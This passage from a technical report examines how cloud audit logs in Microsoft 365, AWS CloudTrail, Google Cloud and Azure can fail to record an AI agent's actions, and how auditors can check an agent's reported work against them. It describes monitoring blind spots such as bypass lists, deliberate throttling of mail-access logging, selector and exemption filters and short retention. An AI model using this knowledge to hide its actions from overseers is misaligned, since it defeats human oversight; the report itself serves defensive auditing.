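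The advice on search events has the same problem. Microsoft leaves these events off by default, and an administrator must enable them for each user. Both Kahsen and the playbook recommend doing so because the entries show what an intruder was looking for. But CISA notes that the command that enables them also takes the owner's list out of Microsoft's management. An organisation that follows the recommendation may therefore miss useful events that Microsoft adds later, unless it checks its lists whenever new ones are released.

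The obvious property to check, AuditEnabled, always displays "True", whatever the mailbox's real setting. Microsoft documents this and gives a different command that returns the real value, but that value is of little use because the default for the whole organisation overrides it. The DefaultAuditSet property is more useful because it shows which of the three lists Microsoft still manages.

An administrator can also put a user on a bypass list, which stops Exchange from logging that user's actions in any mailbox. If an agent works under that user's account, Exchange records none of the agent's mailbox changes, while the log for all other users looks normal. A command shows whether an account is on the list now, but a checker needs to know whether it was on the list when the task ran. It is easier to establish whether the organisation's whole audit log was turned off at that time, because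 Microsoft records a change to that setting as a separate event.

Administrators cannot close some gaps by changing a setting. If a company stores mailboxes in several regions and a user in one region has access to a shared mailbox in another, Exchange does not record that user's actions in the shared mailbox's log. Public folder mailboxes do not support this kind of auditing at all.

### How much one MailItemsAccessed entry covers

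Even with the right licence and settings, the log does not contain one entry for each message someone opened. Microsoft describes two ways of recording access.

The first, called bind, covers access to individual messages, such as when someone reads mail in a browser. Exchange records the ID of each message and combines all such accesses within a two-minute interval into one entry. If the same person opens the same message again within an hour, Exchange leaves out the repeat unless a detail such as the network address or session has changed.

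The second, called sync, covers the desktop version of Outlook, which downloads whole folders. Exchange writes one entry for the folder because an entry for every message would produce a huge log. The entry can't show which messages anyone read, and once the messages are on the computer, a person can open them offline without leaving a trace in the log. Microsoft tells investigators to assume that an intruder who synced a folder obtained everything in it.

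This rule is cautious and workable for an investigator who wants to know what could have leaked. It is less useful for testing an agent's statement that it opened only three messages in a folder. Bind entries could contradict that statement by listing a fourth message, but a sync entry can't confirm or contradict it.

Exchange may also still limit how many mail access entries it records. In June 2024 Microsoft's *Use MailItemsAccessed to investigate compromised accounts* stated that if a mailbox generates more than 1,000 of these entries in less than 24 hours, Exchange stops recording them for the next 24 hours. By May 2026 Microsoft had removed that passage from the guide, without stating there that it had lifted the limit. CISA described the limit as current in January 2025, and in October 2025 *What Did the Attacker Read?*, a guide by the security firm NVISO, still told investigators to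 check for it before anything else. Until Microsoft clarifies the point, it is safer to assume the limit exists.

A thousand entries can represent far more than a thousand messages. An agent that opened 3,000 messages in an hour over a single connection could produce as few as 30 entries, one for each two-minute interval. A mailbox that people and programs use from many devices and sessions would reach the limit sooner. CISA cites Microsoft's estimate that fewer than 1% of mailboxes ever reach the limit, and suggests treating it as a possible sign of misuse when one does. An intruder who knew the rule could try to reach the limit on purpose and then read messages for a day without being recorded.

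The log at least marks this gap with a field called IsThrottled, which shows that Exchange stopped recording. An investigator can therefore identify the 24 hours affected, and Aon's forensic team advises treating every item in the mailbox as possibly opened during that time.

### The log loss of September 2024

Late on 2 September 2024, some of the programs that Microsoft uses to collect log data stopped uploading it properly. A bug that surfaced when Microsoft rolled out a fix for a different problem in its log collection service caused the failure, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*. Some customers permanently lost part of their log data from the following weeks.

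A report that CISO2CISO republished describes the mechanism, citing Microsoft's own document:

1. The collecting program went into a deadlock, a state in which parts of a program wait for each other and none can continue.
2. It went on gathering entries but could no longer send them, so it stored them on the local machine.
3. When that storage filled up before a restart, new entries overwrote the oldest ones.

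The services had therefore generated events that never reached the customer, and no licence or setting on the customer's side would have preserved them. The loss was partial because a machine that restarted in time could still send the events it had stored.

The loss affected sign-in and activity logs in Entra, Microsoft's identity system, and alerts in Sentinel, its security monitoring product. Help Net Security also lists several Azure services, including Virtual Desktop and Logic Apps, which runs automated workflows. The list does not include Exchange's mailbox events. Purview was affected, but through Entra entries that reached it through another affected service.

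Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September. Two weeks later it introduced a workaround, restarting the programs or their servers at regular intervals. This helped only in part, which is probably why sources disagree about the end date. The customer notice seen by Business Insider gives 2 to 19 September. Techzine reports a fix on 30 September, and Digitpatrox, citing Microsoft's post-incident review, reports that some services were affected until 3 October. A careful customer would treat the whole period up to 3 October as doubtful.

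Microsoft told affected customers privately, through its Microsoft 365 portal. The public learned of the loss from Business Insider in early October, before the preliminary post-incident review became public. John Sheehan, a Microsoft vice president, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had informed all affected customers and had fixed the problem by undoing a service change. The notice that Business Insider saw must date from 19 September or later, at least two weeks after Microsoft detected the bug. During those two weeks, a security team that relied on this notice could have unknowingly searched an incomplete log.

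It is unclear whether the log itself showed that entries were missing. Help Net Security describes incomplete data and a separate notice to customers, but mentions no marker in the logs comparable to IsThrottled. Microsoft does not commit to a time by which entries appear in the audit log, so customers who saw a gap on 3 September could have assumed the entries were delayed. Anyone who checks an agent's list straight after a task faces the same uncertainty, because an entry that is absent in the first hour may still arrive.

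Customers can look for gaps in their own logs, but a partial loss is hard to detect. The playbook includes a search that counts the entries of each expected type over 30 days and flags any type with none. CISA recommends it for noticing when a log feed breaks. The search would reveal a service that had stopped sending entries altogether, but not one that still sent half of them. Comparing the counts with those from the same weekdays in August might have revealed a partial loss, at least for a service with steady traffic.

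An investigator checking an agent task from 10 September 2024 against a saved copy of the Entra log also needs Microsoft's notice from that autumn. Without it, the investigator could take the lack of a sign-in record as proof that the agent's account was idle.

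## AWS CloudTrail and the data events it leaves off

CloudTrail, the audit log of Amazon Web Services (AWS), records management events in every customer's account by default and free of charge. It records data events only for customers who turn them on and pay for each one. File writes are data events, so if a customer hasn't turned these on, an AI agent can write thousands of files and leave almost no trace in the log, even when CloudTrail is working as designed.

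Microsoft's customers needed a more expensive licence for each user to log the missing mail events. AWS charges by the event, and the charge is tiny for a typical agent task. A gap in CloudTrail is therefore more likely to come from an unchanged default setting than from the price.

### From an API call to a log file

According to AWS's FAQ, when a program calls an AWS service, CloudTrail creates an event that records the caller, service, action, request parameters and response. Customers can see the event in event history, a trail or an event data store, depending on the event's type and their settings.

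Event history is a searchable list, available by default in every account, of the past 90 days of management events in one Region (a geographical group of AWS data centres). AWS describes it as immutable, and it continues even if the customer deletes every trail.

A trail delivers events as log files to a storage bucket the customer chooses. A trail created in the AWS web console covers every Region enabled in the account, but one created with the command-line tool covers a single Region by default. If an agent creates a table in another Region, a single-Region trail has no entry for it.

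CloudTrail Lake keeps events in event data stores, which customers can search with the database language SQL. AWS closed Lake to new customers on 31 May 2026. *CloudTrail Lake availability change* recommends CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, as a replacement. Existing customers can keep using Lake, but if they only have stores for individual accounts, it won't take in events from accounts they add to their organisation later. A firm with only individual-account stores that opens a separate account for its agents this autumn could miss their activity.

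Every trail and event data store has selectors, the rules that determine which events it receives. AWS's *Logging management events* shows the selector of a new trail, whose only condition is that the event's category must be "Management". Customers can add selectors for data events and for network activity events, which record calls made through a private network connection. They can also turn on Insights events, which flag unusual numbers of calls or errors. All three cost extra and are off by default. A trail's selectors don't affect event history, which never includes data events.

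### Changes that leave no entry by default

The answers to frequent questions tell customers that they must configure a trail to get a "complete record of account activity". But creating a trail is not enough. AWS's *Logging data events* confirms that trails and event data stores leave data events out by default, and its list of them includes many of the changes an agent is likely to make:

| Service | What leaves no entry in a new trail | Operations |
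|---|---|---|
| S3, file storage | Writing or deleting an object, AWS's word for a stored file | PutObject, DeleteObject |
| DynamoDB, a database | Adding, changing or deleting an item in a table | PutItem, UpdateItem, DeleteItem |
| Lambda, which runs customers' code on request | Running a function | Invoke |
| SNS, a notification service | Publishing a message | Publish, PublishBatch |

An administrator who wants CloudTrail to log data events must add each resource type to the trail. There are more than a hundred types, and similar resources can belong to different ones. For example, CloudTrail treats objects in S3 general purpose buckets and objects in S3 directory buckets as separate types. If a trail logs only the first type and an agent starts saving its files in a directory bucket, the trail will have no entries for those files.

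No selector can capture a change made without a call to AWS's API. If an agent connects directly to a PostgreSQL database on AWS and updates rows with SQL, its commands go to the database rather than to AWS's API, so anyone checking those changes needs the database's own log. CloudTrail covers most AWS services, but not all.

### A task with 5,492 actions

Suppose an agent moves a shop's product catalogue to AWS. It creates a bucket, sets the bucket's policy (the rules on who may use it), and writes 4,000 product images as objects. It deletes 250 outdated images one at a time, updates 1,200 items in a DynamoDB table, and invokes a Lambda function 40 times to refresh the shop's web pages. Each image is small enough to upload in one request, and every request succeeds.

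| Action | Number | New trail | With S3 write events | With all three services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create the bucket | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set its policy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Write objects | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Delete objects | 250 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Update table items | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Invoke the function | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 5,492 | 2 | 4,252 | 5,492 |

The new trail records 2 of the 5,492 actions, or 0.04%. Those two entries show that the bucket exists and who is allowed to use it, but they contain no evidence about the images, the table or the function.

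With write events on for S3 only, the trail covers 77% of the actions. It misses 1,240 because it doesn't log DynamoDB or Lambda events. This setting is much better for checking the images, but a checker who sees thousands of the agent's S3 entries and no table updates could more easily conclude, wrongly, that the agent invented the updates.

With data events on for all three services, the trail should have an entry for every request the agent made, but those entries may not cover every change that followed from the task. The entry for a Lambda invocation shows who called which function and when. If the function then edits files or table items, it does so in separate calls under its own identity. A checker who searches only for the agent's identity will miss those calls, even if the trail logged them.

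### What the missing entries would cost

AWS charges $0.10 for every 100,000 data events that a trail delivers to a bucket, while the first copy of management events is free. The whole task produces 5,490 data events:

5,490 ÷ 100,000 × $0.10 = $0.00549

Logging the data events from one run of the task would cost about half a cent. If the agent repeated the task every hour for 30 days, it would produce about 3.95 million data events, which would cost $3.95 to log.

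AWS charges $1,000 for a billion data events a month, or about 386 every second. Storage and analysis cost extra. Each event averages about 1,500 bytes, so a billion take up about 1,400 GB before compression. AWS estimates that compression typically shrinks log files to between a fifth and a tenth of their size, which would leave 140 to 280 GB to store each month.

Sending events straight to CloudWatch costs $0.75 per GB in total, or about $1,050 for the same billion events. Each additional copy is also billed, so if the security team and the developers each have a trail that logs all data events, the company pays twice for delivery.

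At these prices, cost is a reasonable argument against logging every read of a busy website's images, but a weak one against logging an agent's changes. A selector can limit a trail to write events. If 95% of the billion events were reads, logging only the writes would cost $50 a month. A firm could also limit logging to the buckets and tables its agents can change.

The price helps explain why AWS leaves data events off. If AWS turned them on for everyone and still charged for them, customers with busy services would get bills for logs they had not requested. AWS could avoid this by including the events in the price of the service, as Microsoft did with some of its mail events. The Cyber Safety Review Board's proposed minimum standard would require this, and CloudTrail's free log falls well short of that standard.

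AWS (2025) has since added a feature that condenses data events into five-minute summaries of how often people and programs use resources. It saves the customer's staff time but adds $0.03 per 100,000 events to the CloudTrail bill, on top of the charge for delivery. A summary can show an unexpected burst of writes, but matching an agent's list line by line still requires the individual entries.

### What a selector can exclude

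A trail that logs data events from S3 may still leave out particular buckets, operations or users. AWS's *Filtering data events by using advanced event selectors* lists the fields that customers can filter on. Several could hide some or all of an agent's work:

| Filter | Example of a gap it can create |
|---|---|
| Name of the operation | The trail logs new objects but not deletions |
| Resource | The trail leaves out one bucket |
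| Read or write | The trail logs only reads, so it contains no changes |
| Web console session | The trail logs what people do in the console but not what programs do through the API |
| Identity | The trail leaves out everything done under one role |

A role is an identity that a person or program, including an AI agent, can take on temporarily. AWS's example of the identity filter logs all activity in a bucket except that of a role called "bucket-scanner-role". Such a filter makes sense if a security scanner reads every file each night and fills the log with routine entries. But the example excludes every role in the account whose name starts with "bucket-scanner-role". If someone later creates "bucket-scanner-role-agent" for an AI agent, the agent's changes to the bucket also go unlogged.

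AWS announced the filter for trails in April 2025 (*Amazon CloudTrail adds new advanced event selectors for data event logging*, 2025). An auditor who learned how CloudTrail works before then may not think to look for a missing identity.

If a selector has several conditions for the same field, a matching exclusion overrides any inclusions. The order of the conditions doesn't matter, unlike the order of rules in Kubernetes. A trail can have several selectors, so an auditor has to read all of them before concluding that the trail leaves out an event.

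AWS also has an older, simpler kind of selector. A trail cannot use both kinds, and applying the newer kind overwrites any older selectors. Suppose a trail has an older selector for S3 objects, and an administrator applies a new one that covers only DynamoDB. The trail will start recording table updates and stop recording the S3 events, and nobody may notice the gap until they need those events.

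Deletions need particular care because S3 can delete objects individually or in bulk. In the catalogue example, the agent makes a separate DeleteObject call for each of the 250 images, but it could delete them all with one DeleteObjects request. CloudTrail can log both the bulk request and an event for each object deleted. AWS provides a selector that keeps the entry for the request but excludes those for the individual objects. A checker who expects 250 entries would then find only one, even though the agent's list was correct.

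Customers can also turn off management events in a trail or limit them to reads or writes. They can exclude events from KMS, AWS's service for encryption keys, because routine encryption and decryption produce many of them. These choices don't affect event history, so the bucket's creation and the change to its policy would still appear there.

### Order, delay and duplicates

Even with the right selectors, a checker needs to sort CloudTrail's events by time before comparing them with an agent's list. AWS warns that events don't appear in any specific order in the log files, so the entry for deleting an object can come before the entry for writing it.

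Events usually arrive about five minutes after the API call, but AWS's *Getting and viewing your CloudTrail log files* notes that this time is not guaranteed. As with Microsoft's log, an entry that is missing right after a task may still arrive. Events delayed by a fault in the service include an "addendum" field that explains the delay. Because this field is part of the event, it can't alert anyone to an event that hasn't arrived yet.

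A trail can also fail because of a mistake in the customer's settings, such as a bucket policy that prevents CloudTrail from delivering files. CloudTrail keeps trying to deliver them for 30 days, at the usual charge, so an administrator who corrects the policy within that time may still receive the entries. AWS doesn't promise further attempts after that.

AWS designed CloudTrail to deliver each selected event at least once, so the same event occasionally arrives twice. Duplicates usually share an event ID, which makes most of them easy to remove. A checker should remove them before counting, because they can hide missing entries. If the agent lists 5,492 actions for the catalogue task and the log has 5,492 entries, but three are duplicates, the totals match even though three actions have no entry.

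### What the signed digest files prove

CloudTrail can also produce digest files, which let a customer check whether anyone has changed or deleted log files since delivery. The feature is on by default for trails created in the web console. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* and AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* describe how it works:

1. CloudTrail computes a hash, or fingerprint, of each log file it delivers.
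2. Every hour, it creates a digest file that lists the log files delivered in that hour, with their hashes.
3. It includes the signature of the previous digest, so that the digests form a chain.
4. It signs the new digest with a private key, and the customer can check the signature with the matching public key.

If someone deletes a log file, its name and hash remain in the digest. If they also delete the digest, they break the chain of digests. CloudTrail creates a digest even for hours in which it delivered no log files, so a missing digest is noticeable.

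The digests are strong evidence about the files that CloudTrail delivered. For the catalogue task, they could show that the trail's two entries are exactly as CloudTrail wrote them. They would not reveal that the other 5,490 actions are missing, because CloudTrail computes the hashes after it has used the selectors to filter events.

An empty digest proves only that CloudTrail delivered no log files for that hour. AWS describes it as covering an hour with no API activity in the account, which is only true if the trail logs every type of event. Suppose the agent has created its bucket and spends the next two hours writing objects, in an account with no other activity. A trail with the default selector delivers no log files for that work, so at least one hourly digest would be empty and correctly signed even though the agent was making changes throughout that hour.

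Digests are better at revealing that the whole trail was off than that only data events were. If someone stops logging, CloudTrail delivers a final digest, which can cover events up to and including the StopLogging call. When logging resumes, a new chain starts with a digest whose previous-digest fields are empty. A new chain also starts if someone turns digests off and back on, even if the trail kept delivering log files in between. AWS does not list a change of selectors among the causes of a new chain, so an administrator could turn off data events for a week without leaving any sign of it in the digests.

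After a delivery problem, CloudTrail may send digests out of order, which can make the chain look broken until the rest arrive, even if no one tampered with the log. An auditor can check the trail's status for a recent delivery error.

### Finding out when data events were on

To interpret a missing entry, an auditor needs to know which selectors were in force when the agent ran. The AWS command that shows a trail's selectors returns only the current ones. CloudTrail's management events can supply the earlier settings, because changing a trail is itself a management operation. AWS gives CreateTrail as an example of a management event, and PutEventSelectors, which changes what a trail logs, is the same kind of operation. Events include the request parameters, so the entry for PutEventSelectors should show the new selectors, as well as when they changed and whose credential was used to change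 them.

Suppose the catalogue task took place on 14 July 2026, and an auditor looks at the trail on 3 August. The current selectors include write events for S3, DynamoDB and Lambda. The trail contains 4,252 entries for the task, all for S3, and nothing for the 1,200 table updates or the 40 function calls on the agent's list. Judging by the current settings, the agent appears to have reported 1,240 actions that never happened. The history of the settings leads to a different conclusion:

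| Date in 2026 | Event | What the trail logged from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | CreateTrail | Management events |
| 1 June | PutEventSelectors | Management events and S3 writes |
| 14 July | The agent's task | No change |
| 20 July | PutEventSelectors | Management events and writes in S3, DynamoDB and Lambda |

The trail started logging DynamoDB and Lambda events six days after the task. The auditor can therefore use the log to check what the agent listed for the bucket and its images, but has to check the table updates and function calls another way or leave them undecided.

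To reconstruct this history, the auditor looks for the last selector change before the task and checks that nobody changed the selectors or stopped the trail while the agent was working. The auditor can also compare the most recent recorded change with the current selectors. If they differ, the auditor has missed a change or its entry is gone.

Event history is a good source for this because no trail setting can remove entries from it. If the person who runs the agent turns off data events just before a task and turns them on again afterwards, both API calls should still appear in event history with their times, even if that person also turned off management events in the trail. Event history keeps entries for only 90 days, so an auditor who investigates later needs the log files from a trail that kept recording management events.

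An auditor also has to search the right Region. Event history shows one Region at a time, and customers can change a multi-Region trail only from its home Region, where they created it. An auditor who searches the Region where the agent worked may find no changes to the trail's settings, even though they are all recorded in the home Region.

Large companies often divide their work among several AWS accounts and use one organisation trail for all of them. Users in the member accounts can see this trail but cannot stop it or change which events it logs. If the agent and the team that runs it have access only to a member account, they cannot turn off the logging of their own actions. This makes the trail closer to an independent record, although it still depends on the staff who manage it centrally. Changes to its selectors appear in the event history of the account those staff used, not the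 agent's account.

A new setting also takes time to become visible throughout AWS's systems, according to AWS's *Managing data consistency in CloudTrail* (2025). If an administrator turns on data events at 14:00 and the agent starts work a few seconds later, its first actions may leave no entries. Before starting the task, the administrator can use the agent's role to write a test object to the bucket and wait for its entry to appear in the log. Tests of the DynamoDB table and the Lambda function would show whether their events are reaching the log too.

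## Default logging in Google Cloud and Azure

Much like AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure record changes to a resource's settings by default but leave out most reads and writes of its content until the customer turns on logging for them. The steps for turning it on differ between the two platforms, and on both, an agent's changes can still be missing from a log that someone has turned on.

### Google Cloud's four audit logs

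Google Cloud divides its audit logs into four types, and Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs* lists which of them cost money:

| Type | What it records | Default | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admin Activity | Changes that people and programs make to a resource's settings | Always on | Free |
| System Event | Changes that Google's own systems make to those settings | Always on | Free |
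| Policy Denied | Requests that a service refuses because they violate a security policy | On, but customers can choose not to store it | Paid |
| Data Access | Reads of settings, and reads and writes of the customer's data | Off, except for BigQuery | Paid |

Customers cannot turn off the Admin Activity log, even by disabling the Cloud Logging API. Google leaves Data Access logs off by default because they "can be quite large", and customers may have to pay for them.

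Data Access logs have three subtypes: ADMIN_READ for reading settings, DATA_READ for reading content and DATA_WRITE for changing content. As in AWS, administrators can log writes without reads.

BigQuery, Google's service for analysing large tables, is the exception because it writes most of its Data Access entries by default and customers can't disable them. An agent that edits a price list in a new project (Google's unit for grouping resources) therefore leaves entries if the list is in a BigQuery table, but not if it is a file in a bucket.

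### File changes count as "data access"

The default log for Cloud Storage, Google's file storage service, misses changes to files as well as reads, because both belong to the Data Access class. An administrator could assume from the class's name that only reads are missing. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* lists creating, deleting and moving objects under DATA_WRITE, and states that the service writes no Data Access entries unless the customer enables them. Overwriting a file also falls under DATA_WRITE, because it creates a new object under the old name.

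The default log records some changes to a file's access permissions but not others. If an agent uploads a contract and then makes it public, the second step creates an Admin Activity entry. If the agent makes the contract public as part of the upload, the upload creates no such entry, and the default log contains no record of the file or its exposure.

Even with every Data Access log on, the audit log doesn't track changes made by a bucket's lifecycle rules, such as a rule that deletes files after 30 days. If an agent added a rule that removed thousands of old files, the log would show that the agent changed the bucket's settings, but not which files were deleted. The log also doesn't track access to public files. Google suggests using its separate usage logs for both cases.

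A copy has the opposite effect, because it involves both a read and a write and so produces two entries. In the invoice job, with both subtypes on, the 40 copies would produce 80 entries, bringing the total to 121, against the 81 changes on the agent's list. Anyone who compared only the totals might suspect the agent of hiding 40 actions.

Google Cloud Storage logs can also distinguish an agent's work from that of the employee whose account it uses. The program that runs the agent can attach up to four labels, such as a task number, to each request, and Cloud Storage copies them into the log entry. The employee's own deletions would lack these labels. But nothing forces the program to label every request, so an unlabeled deletion could still be the agent's.

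A checker also has to search the project that holds the data, because Google writes Data Access entries there. If an agent runs in one project and edits files in another, its entries are in the second.

### Accounts exempt from Data Access logging

An administrator who turns on Data Access logs can exempt particular principals, Google's term for identities such as users and service accounts. The service then writes no entries for those principals of the types the administrator selected. Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* suggests this for internal testing accounts, and one of its sample configurations exempts a service account from one type of entry for Cloud SQL, a database service.

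If a firm exempted the service account "archive-agent" from DATA_WRITE logging in Cloud Storage, the log would contain the bookkeeper's file changes but not the agent's. Exchange's bypass list and CloudTrail's identity filter can create the same kind of gap.

In Google Cloud, a team that runs an agent and also administers its project may be able to exempt the agent from DATA_WRITE logging, even if it can't disable the log. Companies can group projects into folders and an organisation, and the settings from each level add up. A project's administrator can't turn off a log that the organisation has turned on, but can add principals to the exemption list. In AWS, by contrast, a member account can't change what an organisation trail records.

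Lower levels also inherit exemptions. If someone exempts an account for the whole organisation, a project's administrator can't undo this, and an auditor who checks only the project's settings may miss it. The auditor has to read the settings at every level, including those that apply to all services.

An auditor can use the Admin Activity log to check whether an exemption was in force on the day of a task. Google keeps the exemption list in the same policy that controls access to the project, folder or organisation, and the log should have an entry for each change to that policy. A change at organisation level appears in the organisation's log, not the project's.

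Calls from an account without an exemption can still be missing from the log if the administrator has enabled the wrong subtype. Google decides whether to log a call based on the permissions that the service checks. In Spanner, another Google database, the same operation can check either a write permission or a read permission, depending on how the program calls it. With only DATA_WRITE enabled, the log would omit the calls that check a read permission.

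A customer can also let the service generate Data Access entries but filter them out before storage, which saves money. Google recommends enabling the logs when possible, but suggests that customers can probably exclude them in development projects. A firm may well try out a new agent in a development project.

### An empty search may reflect the searcher's permissions

Google's standard Logs Viewer role lets users read the other three types of audit log, but not Data Access entries in their default location, which require the Private Logs Viewer role. The Editor role doesn't let users read those entries either, so an engineer who can edit the files in a bucket may be unable to see the log of an agent's edits to them.

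An auditor with only the Logs Viewer role might search for the invoice job and find an entry for the new bucket but none for the copies or deletions. The agent may have reported changes it never made, the firm may never have enabled the log, or the entries may exist but the auditor lacks permission to read them. Google's instructions add to the confusion by telling users that if a log type is missing from the search menu, no logs of that type are available in the project. An auditor should check their own role before accepting that explanation.

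Firms can also hide whole groups of entries or single fields from a reader. If they hide email addresses, for example, an auditor might see a deletion but not whose account made it.

A test write, like the one suggested for CloudTrail, can check both that writes are being logged and that the auditor has permission to see the entries. If the agent's account creates a file and the auditor can find the log entry under their own login, both were true at the time of the test.

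### Azure's activity log and resource logs

Azure's activity log records operations on resources and their settings, such as creating a virtual machine or changing who may use a key vault, a store for passwords and encryption keys. According to Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor*, Azure collects these entries without setup, and customers can't change or delete them. Entries usually appear within 3 to 20 minutes. The log typically leaves out reads. Azure stores who created a resource only in this log.

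Resource logs record data events, such as reading a password from a key vault or sending a request to a database. Azure doesn't collect these logs by default. So if an agent creates a storage account, the top-level unit of Azure's file storage, and fills it with files, the default log has an entry for the account but none for the files.

An Azure storage account keeps its files, called blobs, in containers. A container resembles a bucket in AWS or Google Cloud, but Azure can treat it as data. Microsoft's *Best practices for monitoring Azure Blob Storage* classifies operations on an account's data as data events when they go through the storage service's own address. To investigate a mistaken deletion, it recommends searching the resource log for deleted blobs and containers. An agent that deletes a container through that address may therefore leave no log entry by default, whereas Google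 Cloud always logs the deletion of a bucket.

### The diagnostic setting

To keep resource logs, a customer has to create a diagnostic setting that specifies which categories of entries Azure collects from a resource and where it sends them. The destination can be a searchable database called a Log Analytics workspace, another storage account or an outside monitoring system.

Each Azure resource needs its own diagnostic setting, according to Microsoft's *Diagnostic settings in Azure Monitor*, so a firm with 12 storage accounts and 3 key vaults needs at least 15 settings. If an agent then creates another storage account, the activity log records its creation, but Azure doesn't log what happens to the files inside until the account has its own setting. In Google Cloud, one setting can cover Cloud Storage for a whole project, including buckets that an agent creates later.

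Firms can automate the settings with Azure Policy, which applies a company's rules to its resources. But log entries can take up to 90 minutes to start arriving after someone creates a setting, and an agent can fill a storage account in much less time. It is safer to create the account and test its log before the agent begins.

Microsoft divides the log for blobs into three categories, StorageRead, StorageWrite and StorageDelete, and charges for exporting each. If an administrator selects only StorageWrite, a checker could confirm the agent's uploads but not its deletions.

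A diagnostic setting can't filter entries within a category, so it can't leave out a single account. But customers can add a transformation, a rule that changes or drops entries before they reach a Log Analytics workspace. Blob logs support transformations, so an auditor who wants to rule out an exemption for the agent has to check those rules too.

Selecting a log in an Azure diagnostic setting doesn't guarantee that Azure will record it. For Azure SQL Database, selecting the "audit" category doesn't turn on auditing. An administrator has to do that on a separate page. A diagnostic setting can also disappear if the resource's ID contains a non-ASCII character, such as the "ó" in Microsoft's example, "Preproduccón", and the log could be lost as a result.

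### Who made the change, and whether the log is complete

Once a customer enables logging for a key vault, Microsoft records the operation, the caller's network address and the identity from the caller's token. That identity can include both a user and an application ID. If an agent has its own application ID, the log entry could distinguish the agent from the employee whose account it uses.

Azure storage logs may not show who made a request. A program can open a storage account with a shared key or a shared access signature (SAS), a token that grants limited access, and neither identifies an individual. The log then contains only indirect clues, such as the network address and, for a SAS token, a fingerprint of the token's signature. A firm can match these fingerprints to agents if it gives each one a separate token and records which agent received it. Microsoft recommends signing in through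 Entra instead, so that the log includes an ID for the caller.

Even the right settings don't guarantee an entry for every request. Microsoft's *Azure Storage analytics logging* says that an older storage log will record most requests, but that completeness is "not guaranteed". The 2024 version of Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage* also describes the newer resource logs as "best-effort". If an agent lists 4,000 uploads and the log has 3,998, the two missing entries are weak evidence that the agent invented those uploads.

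Resource logs in a storage account also lack the activity log's protection, because customers manage the files and can delete them. According to that 2024 version, Azure Monitor filters out entries about activity in the containers that hold exported logs. Someone with access to such a container could therefore delete part of the log without leaving a resource log entry. Microsoft advises customers to use immutable storage, which prevents changes to the files. Either way, an agent under review should have no access to the account that holds its logs.

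### Five actions on three platforms

The table compares the defaults for private files. "Create a store" means creating a bucket in AWS and Google Cloud or a storage account in Azure, and "change access" means changing the store's settings for who may use it. Every platform can log all five actions, although Google's log has no entries for reads of public files.

| Action | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
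|---|---|---|---|
| Create a store | Logged by default | Logged by default | Logged by default |
| Change access to it | Logged by default | Logged by default | Logged by default |
| Read a file | Available if enabled | Available if enabled | Available if enabled |
| Overwrite a file | Available if enabled | Available if enabled | Available if enabled |
| Delete a file | Available if enabled | Available if enabled | Available if enabled |

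## How long logs are kept and when they are needed

Cloud services delete most log entries after a fixed period, so the record of an action can be gone by the time someone looks for it. Default periods range from 7 to 400 days. In 2026 an Australian government agency learned of a break-in by an AI agent about 12 weeks after it happened. By then, a log with 30-day retention would no longer have held entries from the day of the break-in, and one with 90-day retention would have held them for only about another week.

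### Default retention periods

The table shows how long each service keeps entries if the customer changes nothing.

| Log | What it records | Default retention |
|---|---|---|
| CloudTrail event history | Management events in AWS | 90 days |
| Google Cloud's "_Required" log bucket | Admin Activity and System Event logs | 400 days |
| Google Cloud's "_Default" log bucket | Data Access and Policy Denied logs | 30 days |
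| Azure activity log | Management events in Azure | 90 days |
| Entra, free edition | Sign-ins and changes to accounts | 7 days |
| Entra, P1 or P2 licence | Sign-ins and changes to accounts | 30 days |
| Purview Audit (Standard) | Activity in Microsoft 365 | 180 days |
| Purview Audit (Premium) | Activity in Microsoft 365 | One year for mail, file and Entra entries, 180 days for the rest |
| Google Workspace | Activity in Gmail, Drive, Calendar and similar services | 6 months for most entries |
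| GitHub Enterprise audit log | Activity in a company's GitHub account | 180 days |
| GitHub Git events | Operations on the code, such as pushes | 7 days |

Some of these periods used to be shorter. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* lists a 90-day window, but customers could see only the past 7 days until AWS extended it in December 2017 (AWS, 2017). Microsoft doubled the period for Purview Standard after the Storm-0558 intrusion.

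Google Cloud keeps log entries about settings for 400 days and entries about content for 30 days. If a firm had turned on Data Access logging before the invoice job, the log would have 121 entries at first, but after 30 days only the entry for the new bucket would remain. An auditor would then see the same log as if nobody had ever turned Data Access logging on. The current settings and the Admin Activity log, which records every change to the settings, can show whether it had been turned on, but not what the other 120 entries contained.

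Microsoft deletes Azure activity log entries after 90 days, and these entries are Azure's only record of who created a resource. A firm that finds an unfamiliar storage account in December may be unable to tell whether an employee or an agent created it in August. The firm can avoid this by exporting the log to a Log Analytics workspace, which can keep it for up to 12 years.

According to Microsoft, Entra's free edition begins collecting data only when someone first opens Entra or uses its reporting interface, so earlier activity is missing. Upgrading to a paid licence doesn't bring back entries that have already expired. Even with a paid licence, Entra doesn't store the log of requests that programs make to Microsoft Graph, the shared interface to Microsoft's mail, files and accounts, unless the customer sends it somewhere else. Without that step, an agent can make thousands of requests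 through Graph without leaving an entry in that log.

For companies that use coding agents, the shortest period in the table may matter most. GitHub's *Accessing the audit log for your enterprise* lists a seven-day retention period for Git events, which include agents' pushes. The code normally stays in the repository after that, but the author name on a change is whatever the program that made it was set to write. GitHub also shows only the past three months of the audit log by default, so a search without a date can miss older entries that still exist.

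One task can leave entries in several of these logs. Suppose that on 1 June an agent signs in through Entra with a P1 licence, edits a file in SharePoint (Microsoft's file-sharing service), creates an Azure storage account and pushes code to GitHub. The GitHub entry expires on 8 June, the Entra entry on 1 July, the Azure entry on 30 August and the Purview Standard entry for the file edit on 28 November. On 10 September an auditor would find the file edit but not the push or the creation of the storage account. The sign-in might still appear in Purview, which keeps its own entries from Entra for longer, so an empty search in Entra isn't conclusive.

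### Who can change the period

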